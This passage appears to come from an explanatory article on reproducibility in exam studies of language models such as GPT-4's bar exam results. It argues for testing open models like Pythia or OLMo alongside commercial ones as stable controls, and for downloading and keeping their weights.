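The checklist is not enough for exam studies, though, because it covers the model in detail but includes very little about the exam. A paper could pass with an open model, two untrained graders and no information about the human candidates. The dispute over GPT-4's bar result was mostly about essay marks and percentiles, so a stable model would not have settled it.

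Journals and conferences have been slow to adopt such rules. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, asks reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other guidance on closed models.

### An open model as a fixed reference

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by also giving the exam to an open model. In 2022, Bommarito and Katz planned to do this with the open model families GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Bloom. The GPT-4 study that followed reports scores only for OpenAI's models. If it had included an open one, readers could still run that part of the study today.

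An open model tested alongside a commercial one serves as a control. Suppose the open model gets 120 of 200 questions right both in the original study and in a repeat three years later, while the commercial model drops from 150 to 140. The second researcher has evidently used the right questions and prompts and a working marking program, so the drop probably comes from the commercial model or the software around it. If the open model's score had dropped too, the procedure would be the first thing to check.

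The researcher would still have to read the commercial model's answers, in case an update had changed only their format.

Open models also let researchers measure things that a commercial service does not show. In the bar studies, the models wrote their first, second and third choices. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's stated second choice need not match the probabilities it calculates. With an open model, a researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. The developers of a few models, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, have also published the training data, so researchers can search it for the exam questions.

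An open model's results don't show what a commercial model would have scored. Even closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, as text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT apparently did when asked to rank three choices. An open model from another developer would be even less reliable for predicting how either of them would respond.

Balloccu and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues both urge researchers to use open models instead of closed ones where they can. That advice suits research on how language models work in general, but it would not have suited the Minnesota professors, who wanted to know what their students could do with ChatGPT. Researchers with questions like theirs should test open models in addition to the commercial one, not instead of it.

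Researchers who rent access to an open model can lose it if the host withdraws the model. Sarkar's host withdrew half of the eight models in his ranking within ten weeks. This suggests that renting does not solve the problem of changing versions, although Michaelov and colleagues say it does and suggest it as a cheap option for researchers without powerful computers. Renting is fine for the first test, but researchers should also download the weights, record the date and source, and keep a copy that they can share if the licence allows it.
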